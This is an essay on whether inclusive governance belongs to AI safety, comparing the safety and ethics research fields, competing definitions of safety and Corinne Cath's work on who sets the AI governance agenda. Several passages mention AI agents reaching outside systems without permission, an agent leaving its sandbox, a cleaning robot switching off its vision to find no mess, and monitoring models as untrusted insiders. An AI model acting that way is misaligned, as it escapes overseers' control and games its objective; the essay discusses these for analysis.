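# Is Inclusive Governance Part of AI Safety?

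## How AI safety and AI ethics came to be treated as separate fields

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. AI ethics is the study of fairness, rights, power and responsibility in how AI is made and used. Researchers disagree about which should cover inclusive governance, meaning rule-making and oversight in which the people affected by AI are represented, take part and can hold decision-makers to account. Some see it as a worthwhile matter of justice that is separate from safety, while others see it as part of safety, perhaps the core of it. The label matters in practice because governments have set up institutes, summits and testing programmes in the name of "safety", and work that isn't counted as safety is likely to miss the money and attention they bring.

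Medical translation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a translation model passes every test that developers run on their most advanced systems, and a clinic then uses it in a language in which nobody tested it. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes this type of case without naming a product, but such mistranslations do happen. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Jessica Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, reports that ChatGPT and Google Translate both produced nonsensical phrases and invented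 words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Newer versions may well do better, but the clinic could not find out from the usual tests of advanced systems.

A safety researcher would probably call this a distribution shift, meaning that the model received inputs unlike its training data and performed worse. An ethics researcher would ask why several million people got a product that nobody had checked for them, and where a patient could complain. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different remedies. The safety researcher would call for Tigrinya data and a Tigrinya test, while the ethics researcher would want the people affected to have a say in how clinics use the model and a way to seek redress.

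### The terms

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, defines AI safety as the research, strategies and policies that aim to keep AI systems reliable, aligned with human values and free of serious harm. Technical safety is narrower and covers work on the AI system itself and its containment, including robustness (steady performance on unusual or hostile inputs), testing, monitoring and security.

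AI safety also includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, note that people dispute what "we" want from a system, and that a system aligned in one context may not be aligned in another. For example, the translation model may work as its developers intended in English but do something dangerous in Tigrinya.

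Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. According to Orembo, government safety institutes test whether these models can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive their evaluators or act on their own in unsafe ways. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes such evaluations as routine at both safety institutes and AI laboratories. They are sensible tests of what a model can do, but a model that confuses antibiotics with insecticides can pass all of them.

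Inclusive governance has three components, and a country or a patient can have one without the others.

Representation means that affected groups or countries, or people who speak for them, are present where decisions are made. On the UN panel, for example, eight of the 40 members come from African countries, including one from Ethiopia, while the United States and China have two each. The members serve in a personal capacity, so they have no mandate to speak for any government. The panel cites a count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, most of them in the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, which some writers call the "Global Majority").

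Participation means taking part in a decision, and it ranges from being informed to holding power over the outcome. Bristow and colleagues mention the Collective Intelligence Project's Alignment Assemblies, which gather public input on AI, and Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme funded by OpenAI. Where such exercises fall in that range depends on what happens to the answers. A company that reads them and then does as it likes has consulted people, but participants hold power if their answers bind the company.

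Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to authorities who can act on them. Orembo describes an automated welfare system that lacks accountability because it offers no way to appeal. Representation does not guarantee accountability, since a Tigrinya speaker could have a compatriot on the UN panel and still have no one to contact about the insecticides.

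### Different worries, venues, money and words

The two fields began with different problems. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace the alignment community to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, and note that many of its current members want above all to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction. People in the alignment camp think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents nobody can control. People in the ethics camp, at least when Bristow and colleagues wrote, thought the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future was negligible or even zero. This underlying factual disagreement affects, among other things, how urgent each side thinks the problem is and how far each trusts the other's motives.

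The two agendas also differ in values. The alignment agenda is mostly utilitarian and focuses on the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone could accept all of the alignment camp's forecasts and still think that a patient in Tigray has a stronger claim to attention this year.

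The fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own since 2018, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work often appears in preprints and on blogs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore had to use different kinds of sources when they compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey, 35 laboratories, and individual researchers.

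Words such as "injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" appear almost entirely in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic", "backdoor" and "out-of-distribution" in the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found mentions of participatory methods only in the ethics papers. Governance appears in both sets of papers, but with different meanings. Ethics researchers mostly treat it as a way to assign liability and hold someone accountable, while safety researchers more often treat it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable throughout their use.

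These findings describe the fields as they are and are not evidence about where participation ought to belong. Some of the contrast also comes from the method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded safety papers about a single application, such as electrical grids, but report no such filter for the ethics conferences. A study of medical translation would therefore probably have entered the data only if AIES or FAccT had published it. They also worked from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed participation in a safety paper that discusses it only in the main text.

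Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety and ethics papers have grown more alike, mainly because the safety papers have become more like the ethics papers. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and compared the two sets of papers year by year. They caution that AI writing tools may lately have made everyone's abstracts sound the same. They favour joint work on problems the fields already share.

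The record on funding consists mostly of competing claims. People in AI ethics say that existential risk draws funds, students and official attention away from present harms, while some in the alignment camp deny that any such imbalance exists, as Bristow and colleagues report. The organisations from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew safety papers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Research, DeepMind and Meta, so companies that build the models also fund some of the research into their safety. This gives safety researchers access that outsiders lack, but it also gives critics a reason to ask whose problems the research addresses.

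### The quarrels of 2023

These differences became an open quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Another group of researchers working on the social risks of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harms the industry was already causing. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in the ethics camp then called the other side elitist and its fears hype, and their opponents replied that this was name-calling rather than argument. The opponents also compared working only on bias, while ignoring uncontrollable AI, to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

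In September the British government announced an AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI", to be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The University of Edinburgh's Edinburgh Futures Institute explained the term at the time as meaning emerging and future systems, not yet deployed, that might greatly surpass existing ones. By that definition, a translation tool already used in a clinic was outside the summit's main business, even if it translated badly. The institute also asked whether investing in technical expertise alone would lead to safety.

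Others were blunter. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and argued that certification would never make such models safe. Jeni Tennison, who campaigns for participatory governance of data, wrote that the focus on existential risk came from the values of "predominantly rich cis white men". That claim about motives has no bearing on whether the risk is real. Inclusive governance did not fit entirely within AI ethics either. In the same post, Tennison said she was much more interested in governance than in ethics, because she thought ethics principles had done little to stop bad outcomes or give people any agency.

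The summit went ahead, and Okolo calls it a watershed for international attention to AI safety. She also reports criticism of how the organisers chose participants and of how few poorer countries attended. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments also founded AI safety institutes and linked them in an international network for the technical side of the work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*. This gave the safety side of the dispute between research communities official staff and budgets.

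Over the year to October 2026, laboratories' own AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) repeatedly reached outside systems without permission, so worries about control were no longer based only on forecasts. The United Nations panel's report covered both agents that violate their instructions and the Tigrinya mistranslations. The panel presented the report in Geneva in July, but according to Orembo, the meeting's session on safety dealt with making national frameworks compatible and did not define safety.

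### Three positions

Few people hold the purely technical view, that AI safety means only technical safety, but it has the advantage of clarity. An engineer can find out whether a model mistranslates "antibiotics", then fix the fault or block the languages in which the model fails. Whether Tigrinya speakers should sit on a committee is a question of political philosophy, and a field that tries to answer both kinds of question may answer neither well. Still, Bristow and colleagues found that both camps accept the need for strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. They could hardly reject regulation, because somebody has to require the Tigrinya test and decide what score is good enough, and those are acts of governance.

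A more common view grants all this and holds that expert governance is enough, meaning that specialists, companies and officials make the rules and oversee AI, and affected people have no formal role. One version is what the Knight First Amendment Institute calls model-centric governance, which relies on better testing, safeguards on a model's inputs and outputs, and limits on access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its supporters argue that action at the point of training and release reduces the risks of every later use. They can also point to aviation, where flying is very safe even though passengers do not vote on how often airlines inspect wings. Similarly, a regulator could order companies to test medical translation in every language in which they offer it, without involving patients. If that would work, inclusive governance may still be fair or democratic,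 but safety does not depend on it. This makes the case for expert governance much harder to answer than the purely technical view.

People who think safety includes inclusive governance reply that someone first has to notice that Tigrinya is missing. Okolo wants affected communities to participate meaningfully in AI development and in the debate about safety. Orembo wants civil society groups built into the oversight system, because they often encounter harms long before those harms appear in any formal report. Some safety researchers also support this position. The 2024 *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* lists democratic decision-making about AI and feedback from diverse stakeholders before deployment, alongside work on model interpretability.

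One can claim modestly that inclusive governance is one helpful safeguard among several, or more ambitiously that it is a core safeguard without which the others cannot work. The ambitious claim needs far more proof.

Some proposals for wider inclusion are compatible with expert governance. Orembo also proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce expertise. If only specialists ran it, it would still be expert governance, but covering more of the world. Deciding between the two views would require cases in which competent, well-funded specialists missed a danger or set the wrong limit on it, and the people exposed to it would have done better.

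## What counts as AI safety, and whether governance falls inside it

Whether the untested Tigrinya translation counts as a safety failure depends on the definition of AI safety, and researchers use at least four. The definitions differ on which harms matter and on whether safety is a property of the AI model alone or also of the people and institutions around it.

### Four definitions

Some researchers reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), for example, AI safety "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By this definition, an AI error such as a garbled prescription is a matter for AI safety only if it reveals something about systems that might one day escape human control.

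Others treat safety as a property of the AI system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. Harm of any size counts, including the garbled prescription. But the harm has to be unintended, so a criminal who gets working malware out of a model has not found a safety failure in this sense. A stricter version covers only the model, meaning the trained network without the software, users and organisations around it.

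In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes any harm, from an insulting autocomplete suggestion to human extinction, and any method of addressing it. The definition describes a field of work rather than safety as a property, so it is compatible with any view about where safety lies.

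The remaining definition also treats safety as a property, but of the model together with its users and institutions. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety in different ways but agreed that it depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) rejects assessing a model's safety in isolation, because prompts, connected tools and users' routines all change how the model behaves. On this view, the clinic's translation tool may be safe if a nurse who speaks Tigrinya checks every leaflet and unsafe if nobody does, even though the model is the same.

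The term "AI safety" has generally broadened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts an influential 2016 list of safety problems, all of them accidents, with a later list that adds "systemic safety", the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that fear of catastrophe helped to broaden the term by making it prominent. International reports now use it for the whole range of risks from advanced AI.

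### The argument for counting every harm

Many safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that the same researchers often don't follow it. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they use a word. The Wikipedia entry on AI safety illustrates the gap. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Research on bias, misinformation and privacy clearly qualifies under the manifest concept, yet many people in the field treat it as marginal or as belonging to another field.

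Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts of AI safety in use. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and recommending ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, judging each by whether it explains why the work that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

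They have a good case on the first purpose. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contains both, so a definition that includes the instructions but excludes the hate speech separates two results of one mechanism. Similarly, if AI helped destroy democracy, that would be a scaled-up version of something misinformation researchers already study. The Engineering Conception has the opposite defect, because it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which the field regards as central even though nobody does it with engineering methods.

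Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine three research communities. One chooses projects and advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, while the other two add a restriction, one to catastrophes and one to engineering. The unrestricted community does best, but this result is almost guaranteed because they stipulate that it always picks by merit. Actual funders cannot observe expected harm reduction, so they rely on reputations, labels and guesses. A specialised field might also prevent more harm by knowing one subject well. The argument therefore shows only that a perfectly informed funder should ignore the narrower boundaries.

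They also offer more practical reasons. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a researcher who studies present systems must also claim that the results will carry over to future ones, and the people most willing to claim this already believe in the catastrophic agenda. The narrow definition also lets a company talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harms it causes now.

One objection to the Safety Conception is that it puts catastrophic risks at a disadvantage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks lose only their automatic priority, and that work on them will still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect it will not, but that is a forecast and does not follow from the definition. One can accept the definition and expect the opposite, perhaps more readily after a year in which laboratories' agents repeatedly reached systems they had no permission to enter.

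Another objection is that such a broad definition is trivial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it still excludes much of the ethical work on AI. They write that questions about power and legitimacy (whether the people bound by a decision have reason to accept it) are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". Proposals for accountability can help reduce harm, but in their view primarily seek justice for people whom AI has already harmed. The definition also excludes research into new forms of political representation.

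Even the broadest of the four definitions covers only some inclusive governance, because it admits only governance proposals that aim to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote it for research projects, and extending it to institutions gives an odd result. A panel of Tigrinya-speaking patients would count as AI safety if a health ministry convened it to find dangerous mistranslations, but not if the ministry convened it because patients have a right to be heard. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make this less odd by allowing one piece of work to belong to several fields, so a panel with both aims would count as AI safety and also belong to another field.

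### The case for a purely technical field

The opposing case starts with the fact that a committee cannot align a model. If a parliament banned translation software from turning antibiotics into insecticides, the software would keep making the error until someone fixed it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls reliable control over the behaviour of powerful models "a largely unsolved technical problem". Korzekwa (2023) writes in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many policy proposals "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI".

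A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that a safety standard is not part of a car's safety, however useful it may be. The commenter imagines a car with a metal rod that meets such a standard, and expects that most people would call the car exactly as safe if the rod were the same but the standard didn't exist.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's planned technical work, including two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals, using AI to help supervise systems that people can no longer supervise unaided. In case this fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Wider participation in governance seems unlikely to make any of this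 work easier.

The next premise is that a field needs problems it can measure. When Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, public discussion focused on superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They proposed studying accidents instead, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, switch off its vision so that it finds no mess, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. They suggested experiments for each type of problem. One of their five problems, robustness to unfamiliar inputs, fits the Tigrinya case well, since they wanted a model to perform well on new inputs and to detect when it was performing badly.

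In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called the field of AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" and proposed that safety research pursue goals that can be measured separately from how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the single dimension along which the models' results on 12 general tests differed most. This dimension captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation above roughly 40% meant that the test largely measured general ability, so a company could improve its "safety" score simply by building a bigger model.

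MT-Bench, a common test of whether answers match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability, which makes it a poor measure of safety by this standard. Three tests of social bias passed, with correlations of 33%, 29% and minus 37%, but two others failed at around 76%. These results are for 2024 models, and the numbers would differ today. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test a good one. Under the requirement that safety problems be measurable and distinct from capability, some tests of social bias, a subject from AI ethics, qualified, while some of what developers called alignment did not.

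The last premise is that a term covering every harm gives researchers no guidance. Knowing that AI safety includes bias, job losses, bioweapons and electricity use does not help a researcher decide what to work on. Shah and colleagues accordingly limit their work to misuse by a user and misalignment, leaving out honest mistakes by the AI and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations and systems, and that no change to any one of them would have prevented. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because they "often require new norms or institutions", which a developer has little power to create.

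The people who supply these premises mostly don't conclude that the word "safety" should be kept for technical work and everything else called by its own name, even though the premises together suggest it. Amodei and colleagues "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and they list fairness and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom among competing companies. Even the commenter with the metal rod thinks that using a rod without a safety standard would be quite dumb. They defend a division of labour in which engineers do what engineers can do. That is sensible, and one can accept it without believing that safety is only engineering.

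### What the technical case leaves out

Aligning a model takes engineers, but they cannot work out from the model alone what to align it with. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger make this point in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. The British government wanted the Bletchley summit to address the risk of AI that was no longer aligned with "our values and intentions", and they ask which technical expert is trained to decide whose values and intentions those are. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* makes the point more precisely. Mathematical methods can combine many people's preferences into one objective for an AI system, but they do not determine who has a say, how to measure what they want, or how much weight each person gets, so someone has to decide these things before the optimisation starts.

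Vallor and Luger also appeal to history. Car designers built seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. These serious failures by technically competent people are strong evidence against leaving safety to one narrow profession, but weaker evidence against expert governance. When Vallor and Luger list who else should help design a safe car, they name experts in human bodies, driver behaviour, vision, law and economics, and a good physiologist might have caught both faults. They later ask whether readers would trade justice, rights or democracy for safety, a question that makes sense only if democracy is something other than safety.

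A related problem is that we may be measuring the wrong object. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The text of a phishing email is an ordinary message about something like an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They think the view that safety is a property of the model survives because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could check a model's safety before release and would be liable only when the model failed to meet its guarantee.

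Their argument has limits, some of which they state themselves. Certain outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong whatever anyone does with them, and a model should refuse to make them. They also expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. This seems right. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), model-level tests give valuable baselines but often fail to predict how safe a deployed system will be, because that depends on who is using it and why.

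Treating safety as a property of the whole system rather than the model does not necessarily involve the public. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer describes an image classifier whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside might be. The safety belongs to the system rather than to the AI, but an engineer still designed it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a strongly worded preprint, attributes institutional safety failures to missing logs, commercial incentives and the lack of anyone who can override a system, and describes these as "properties of systems in society". Its section heading "Why Model-Level Safety Will Always Fail" overstates the argument, which shows only that work on models is not enough. The preprint proposes requiring official approval before deployment, similar to airworthiness certification for aircraft or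 the approval of medicines, both of which are run by specialists.

Limiting AI safety to catastrophes doesn't exclude governance either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take the danger of misaligned AGI seriously, but point out that AGI that reliably does what people want could also serve people who want a massacre. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, and conclude that "especially good governance" seems essential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is entirely about catastrophe, yet its account of accidents includes interactions with people, tools and institutions. A definition of AI safety can therefore limit which harms the field covers while allowing a broad range of methods. It could also include every kind of harm but only work that changes models.

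A term can also be broad and still be useful. Medicine covers everything from acne to plague, and the term remains useful because the field has specialities. AI safety can have specialities too, and a researcher can work in more than one. Victoria Krakovna, for example, is an author of both the DeepMind paper and the sociotechnical agenda.

### Belonging to safety, and being at its core

People who say that inclusive governance is "part of" AI safety can mean three different things, and the evidence they need depends on which.

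Something can be part of AI safety by definition. For example, limiting a classifier to two outputs is part of what makes it safe, and under the Safety Conception, research that aims to prevent harm is safety research even if it fails. Showing that something belongs in this way requires no evidence beyond the definition, so it is easy to do but has little value.

Something can instead cause safer outcomes. A safety standard doesn't make any particular metal rod stronger, but cars built under a good standard will probably contain fewer weak rods. Whether the standard works is an empirical question, as is whether including patients in oversight reduces dangerous mistranslations.

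Governance can instead be a neighbouring good, meaning that people have reason to want it whether or not it makes anything safer. For example, having to compensate a patient who took the wrong drug might make the supplier more careful, but the patient would deserve the money even if it didn't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much of accountability in this category.

The ambitious claim, that the other safeguards depend on inclusive governance as a core layer, is also causal. Testing it means removing inclusive governance, keeping the other safeguards in place, and checking whether they still work.

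*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the safety of an AI that makes honest predictions and has not been trained to pursue their effects. The argument "addresses only the Predictor's own potential misalignment", and it assumes that the people who deploy the system restrict their choices to explicit criteria that someone audits. Without that assumption, the mathematics is still valid but no longer gives the promised assurance about the deployed system. Auditing is therefore a core part of this safety argument. But a team of engineers could do the auditing, so the example does not show that affected people must take part in oversight.

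It also shows how easily one can misapply the test. A regulator still exists after patients are taken off its board. If one instead imagines removing the whole regulator and finds that the system fails, one has shown the value of governance but mistakenly credited it to inclusion. Inclusive governance should be compared with competent expert governance, and the answer may vary with the hazard (a state of a system or its surroundings that can lead to harm) and with how long one waits.

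### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases. For the accident investigator, it asks about someone who would do the same job for AI.

| Case | Preventing catastrophe | Property of the AI system | Preventing any harm | Property of the system with its users and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox | Yes, if it bears on loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
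| A benefits system wrongly accuses people | No | The errors count, the missing appeal does not | Yes | Yes |
| An accident investigator | Only for catastrophic accidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| A frontier rule that only developers wrote | Yes | No, though the behaviour it requires does | Yes | Yes |

The two right-hand columns admit everything, which is the triviality objection in practice. The core-layer test separates the cases better.

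A sandbox is a computing environment in which developers can run an AI agent without letting it affect anything outside. The technical safeguards against escape are core to AI safety, because without containment, monitoring and the ability to cut off access, any oversight body would learn about an escape too late to stop it. Removing affected people from the oversight body while keeping competent specialists would not weaken the sandbox, so inclusion fails the test here, at least for containment. An outside organisation whose servers the agent reached might well notice before the laboratory did, but to report the escape it would need a working contact address, not a seat on a board.

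The result is different for the benefits system. Suppose a government uses software to flag fraudulent claims, officials treat each flag as proof, and the people accused cannot appeal. Engineers can still monitor the error rate, but to do so accurately they need to know which accusations were wrong. If nobody can contest an accusation, the agency will record false accusations as detected fraud. The monitoring then relies on bad data, and retraining the software on the same records may make it more confident in its mistakes. A way for accused people to get decisions corrected therefore looks like a core layer for this hazard.

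Supporters of expert governance can reply that independent auditors could reinvestigate a random sample of accusations without giving claimants any power. That might well reveal the error rate, but it would not help most of the wrongly accused. How well audits substitute for giving claimants power therefore depends on whether these people's continuing losses count as part of the harm. Under the Safety Conception they should, because they result from the deployment of an AI system. Defining safety as avoiding "unintended" harm also creates a problem. If ministers wanted a harsh system and accepted that it would produce some false accusations, the harm would arguably be intended and so would not count as a safety issue.

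Whether accident investigators are core to aviation safety depends on the period considered. If their job were abolished tonight, tomorrow's flights would be as safe as today's. But over the years, manufacturers and regulators would lose a main source of knowledge about what goes wrong, and their checklists and certificates would become less reliable as aircraft changed. For AI, the effects of such a loss would probably appear sooner. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that aircraft software is frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. The sociotechnical agenda proposes studying AI accidents in their social setting to learn from them.

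The investigator is also an awkward example for supporters of inclusion. The investigator's work is a form of governance that prevents harm and may be indispensable, but it requires independence and technical skill. Passengers and bereaved families can supply evidence and ask questions, and they may have a strong claim to a full explanation, but the investigator can reach findings without giving them a vote.

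Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a rule that the company wrote for itself. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if so, adds security measures and restricts deployment. This is both governance and AI safety, even under the catastrophic definition, so the two categories overlap. The company can run the tests and apply the restrictions without outsiders, but it has an incentive not to test too thoroughly. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company which looks too hard for ways to misuse its model may find one that it can't fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They recommend that third parties with better incentives look for misuses instead.

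So some outside check may be core to a rule of this kind, but it need not be inclusive, because a well-funded public inspector could check just as thoroughly. Shah and colleagues want a structured argument that the safeguards reduce risk "to adequate levels". Tests can estimate the level of risk, but whether that level is adequate is a judgement about how much danger other people should put up with, and the case for inclusion is stronger there.

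### Membership and importance

Deciding whether something counts as AI safety doesn't settle how much it matters. Under the Safety Conception, a study of a recipe assistant that causes people to slightly burn their dinners and a study of engineered pandemics both belong to the field, though no reasonable funder would give them equal priority. Accountability that serves only justice falls outside the field under the same definition, but it may matter more than anything inside the field to someone whom a computer has falsely accused of fraud.

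The exclusions in technical research don't show which risks are important either. Shah and colleagues leave out the AI's honest mistakes because they think these are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. But they leave out structural risks, which they describe as "a much bigger category", because a developer can do little about them alone.

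## Cath's argument about who sets the agenda for AI governance

Whoever decides which AI risks a government or a research field takes up can easily overlook the ones that fall on other people. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who studies the people who build and govern the internet, has asked since at least 2018 who makes these decisions. Her work can be used to argue that inclusive governance is part of AI safety, although she doesn't make that argument herself.

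### The introduction of 2018

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is Cath's introduction to the eight articles in an issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which she edited with three colleagues while she was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. At least a dozen countries had put forward AI strategies in the first half of that year, while companies were writing their own AI principles and trying to influence new regulation. Cath calls the companies' efforts "laudable" but asks who sets the agenda for AI governance, what cultural logic that agenda reflects, and who benefits from it.

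Cath's best evidence on who sets the agenda is the membership of the High-Level Expert Group, which the European Commission had recently appointed to work with it on a European AI strategy. Of the 52 members, 17 came from academia, only four came from civil society, and almost half appeared to come from industry, although some members' affiliations were unclear. Cath also mentions the US Senate hearing about the misuse of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Several senators asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, how his own company should be regulated.

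Cath uses "cultural logic" to mean the assumptions that the people in charge bring with them. Most of the leading companies are American, and she worries that an agenda built around their needs will suit other places badly. European privacy law, for example, is very different from American law. Another assumption is that AI is a black box, too complicated for outsiders to understand. Cath responds by quoting the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable and that using inadequate technology is malpractice by whoever controls the system. She adds that the idea of inscrutable technology often serves to justify the industry's close involvement in policy.

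Kroll's claim that algorithms are understandable is weaker now than in 2018, since even developers only partly understand how their large language models work internally. But his point about responsibility still holds, because a clinic that can't predict what its translation software will do has good reason to check the output before giving it to patients.

Cath argues that the turn to AI strengthens the market position of companies that already hold large amounts of data and makes their inclusion in regulation seem legitimate. She quotes Paul Nemitz, who wants critics to start from the technological, economic and political power of five large companies. She also cites the lawyer Vidushi Marda, who found that India's debate about AI focused on innovation and economic growth at the expense of social and ethical questions. Cath adopts Marda's view that civil society groups are often closest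 to the people affected and should have an equal seat at the table.

Marda's case counts against treating representation as mainly a matter of countries. If government and industry dominate the debate within India, a seat for India at an international meeting may go to one of them.

Cath ends by calling for "equitable stakeholder representation" in the regulation of AI, more initiatives from outside the United States, and attention to concerns from the Global South. She doesn't specify how many seats would be equitable or whether the people who hold them should have a vote.

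The introduction is about governance and makes no claim about "AI safety" by name. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing artificial intelligence* (2018), which announced the issue, Cath again presented representation and equity as questions of governance. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021), a later commentary on algorithm registers, doesn't link them to AI safety either. It even calls the philosopher Luciano Floridi's dismissal of talk about superintelligence and "nasty robots" a "valid critique".

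### Five steps from the agenda to safety

Anyone who wants to get from Cath's work to a conclusion about AI safety therefore has to supply some of the reasoning. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. The people who set the agenda for AI governance decide which harms count.
2. Those people are a narrow group.
3. So some harms go unaddressed, particularly harms to people outside the group.
4. Those harms are failures of AI safety.
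5. Wider representation would bring them onto the agenda.

Cath argues that the group setting the agenda for AI governance is narrow. She comes close to claiming that this group decides which harms count, but only asks whether equity, social justice and human rights are "out of scope for the organisations pushing the agenda".

In a 2024 interview with AlgoSoc, *On the importance of a more diverse and inclusive tech sector*, Cath comes closest to arguing that harms go unaddressed. She describes the technology sector as still largely male, white and western, and says that such people are "often late to understanding" how AI might affect other communities. This is weaker than saying the harms go unaddressed, since people who understand a harm late may still address it. She calls for wider representation, but her later research gives reasons to doubt that representation alone achieves much. She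 does not claim that the neglected harms are safety failures.

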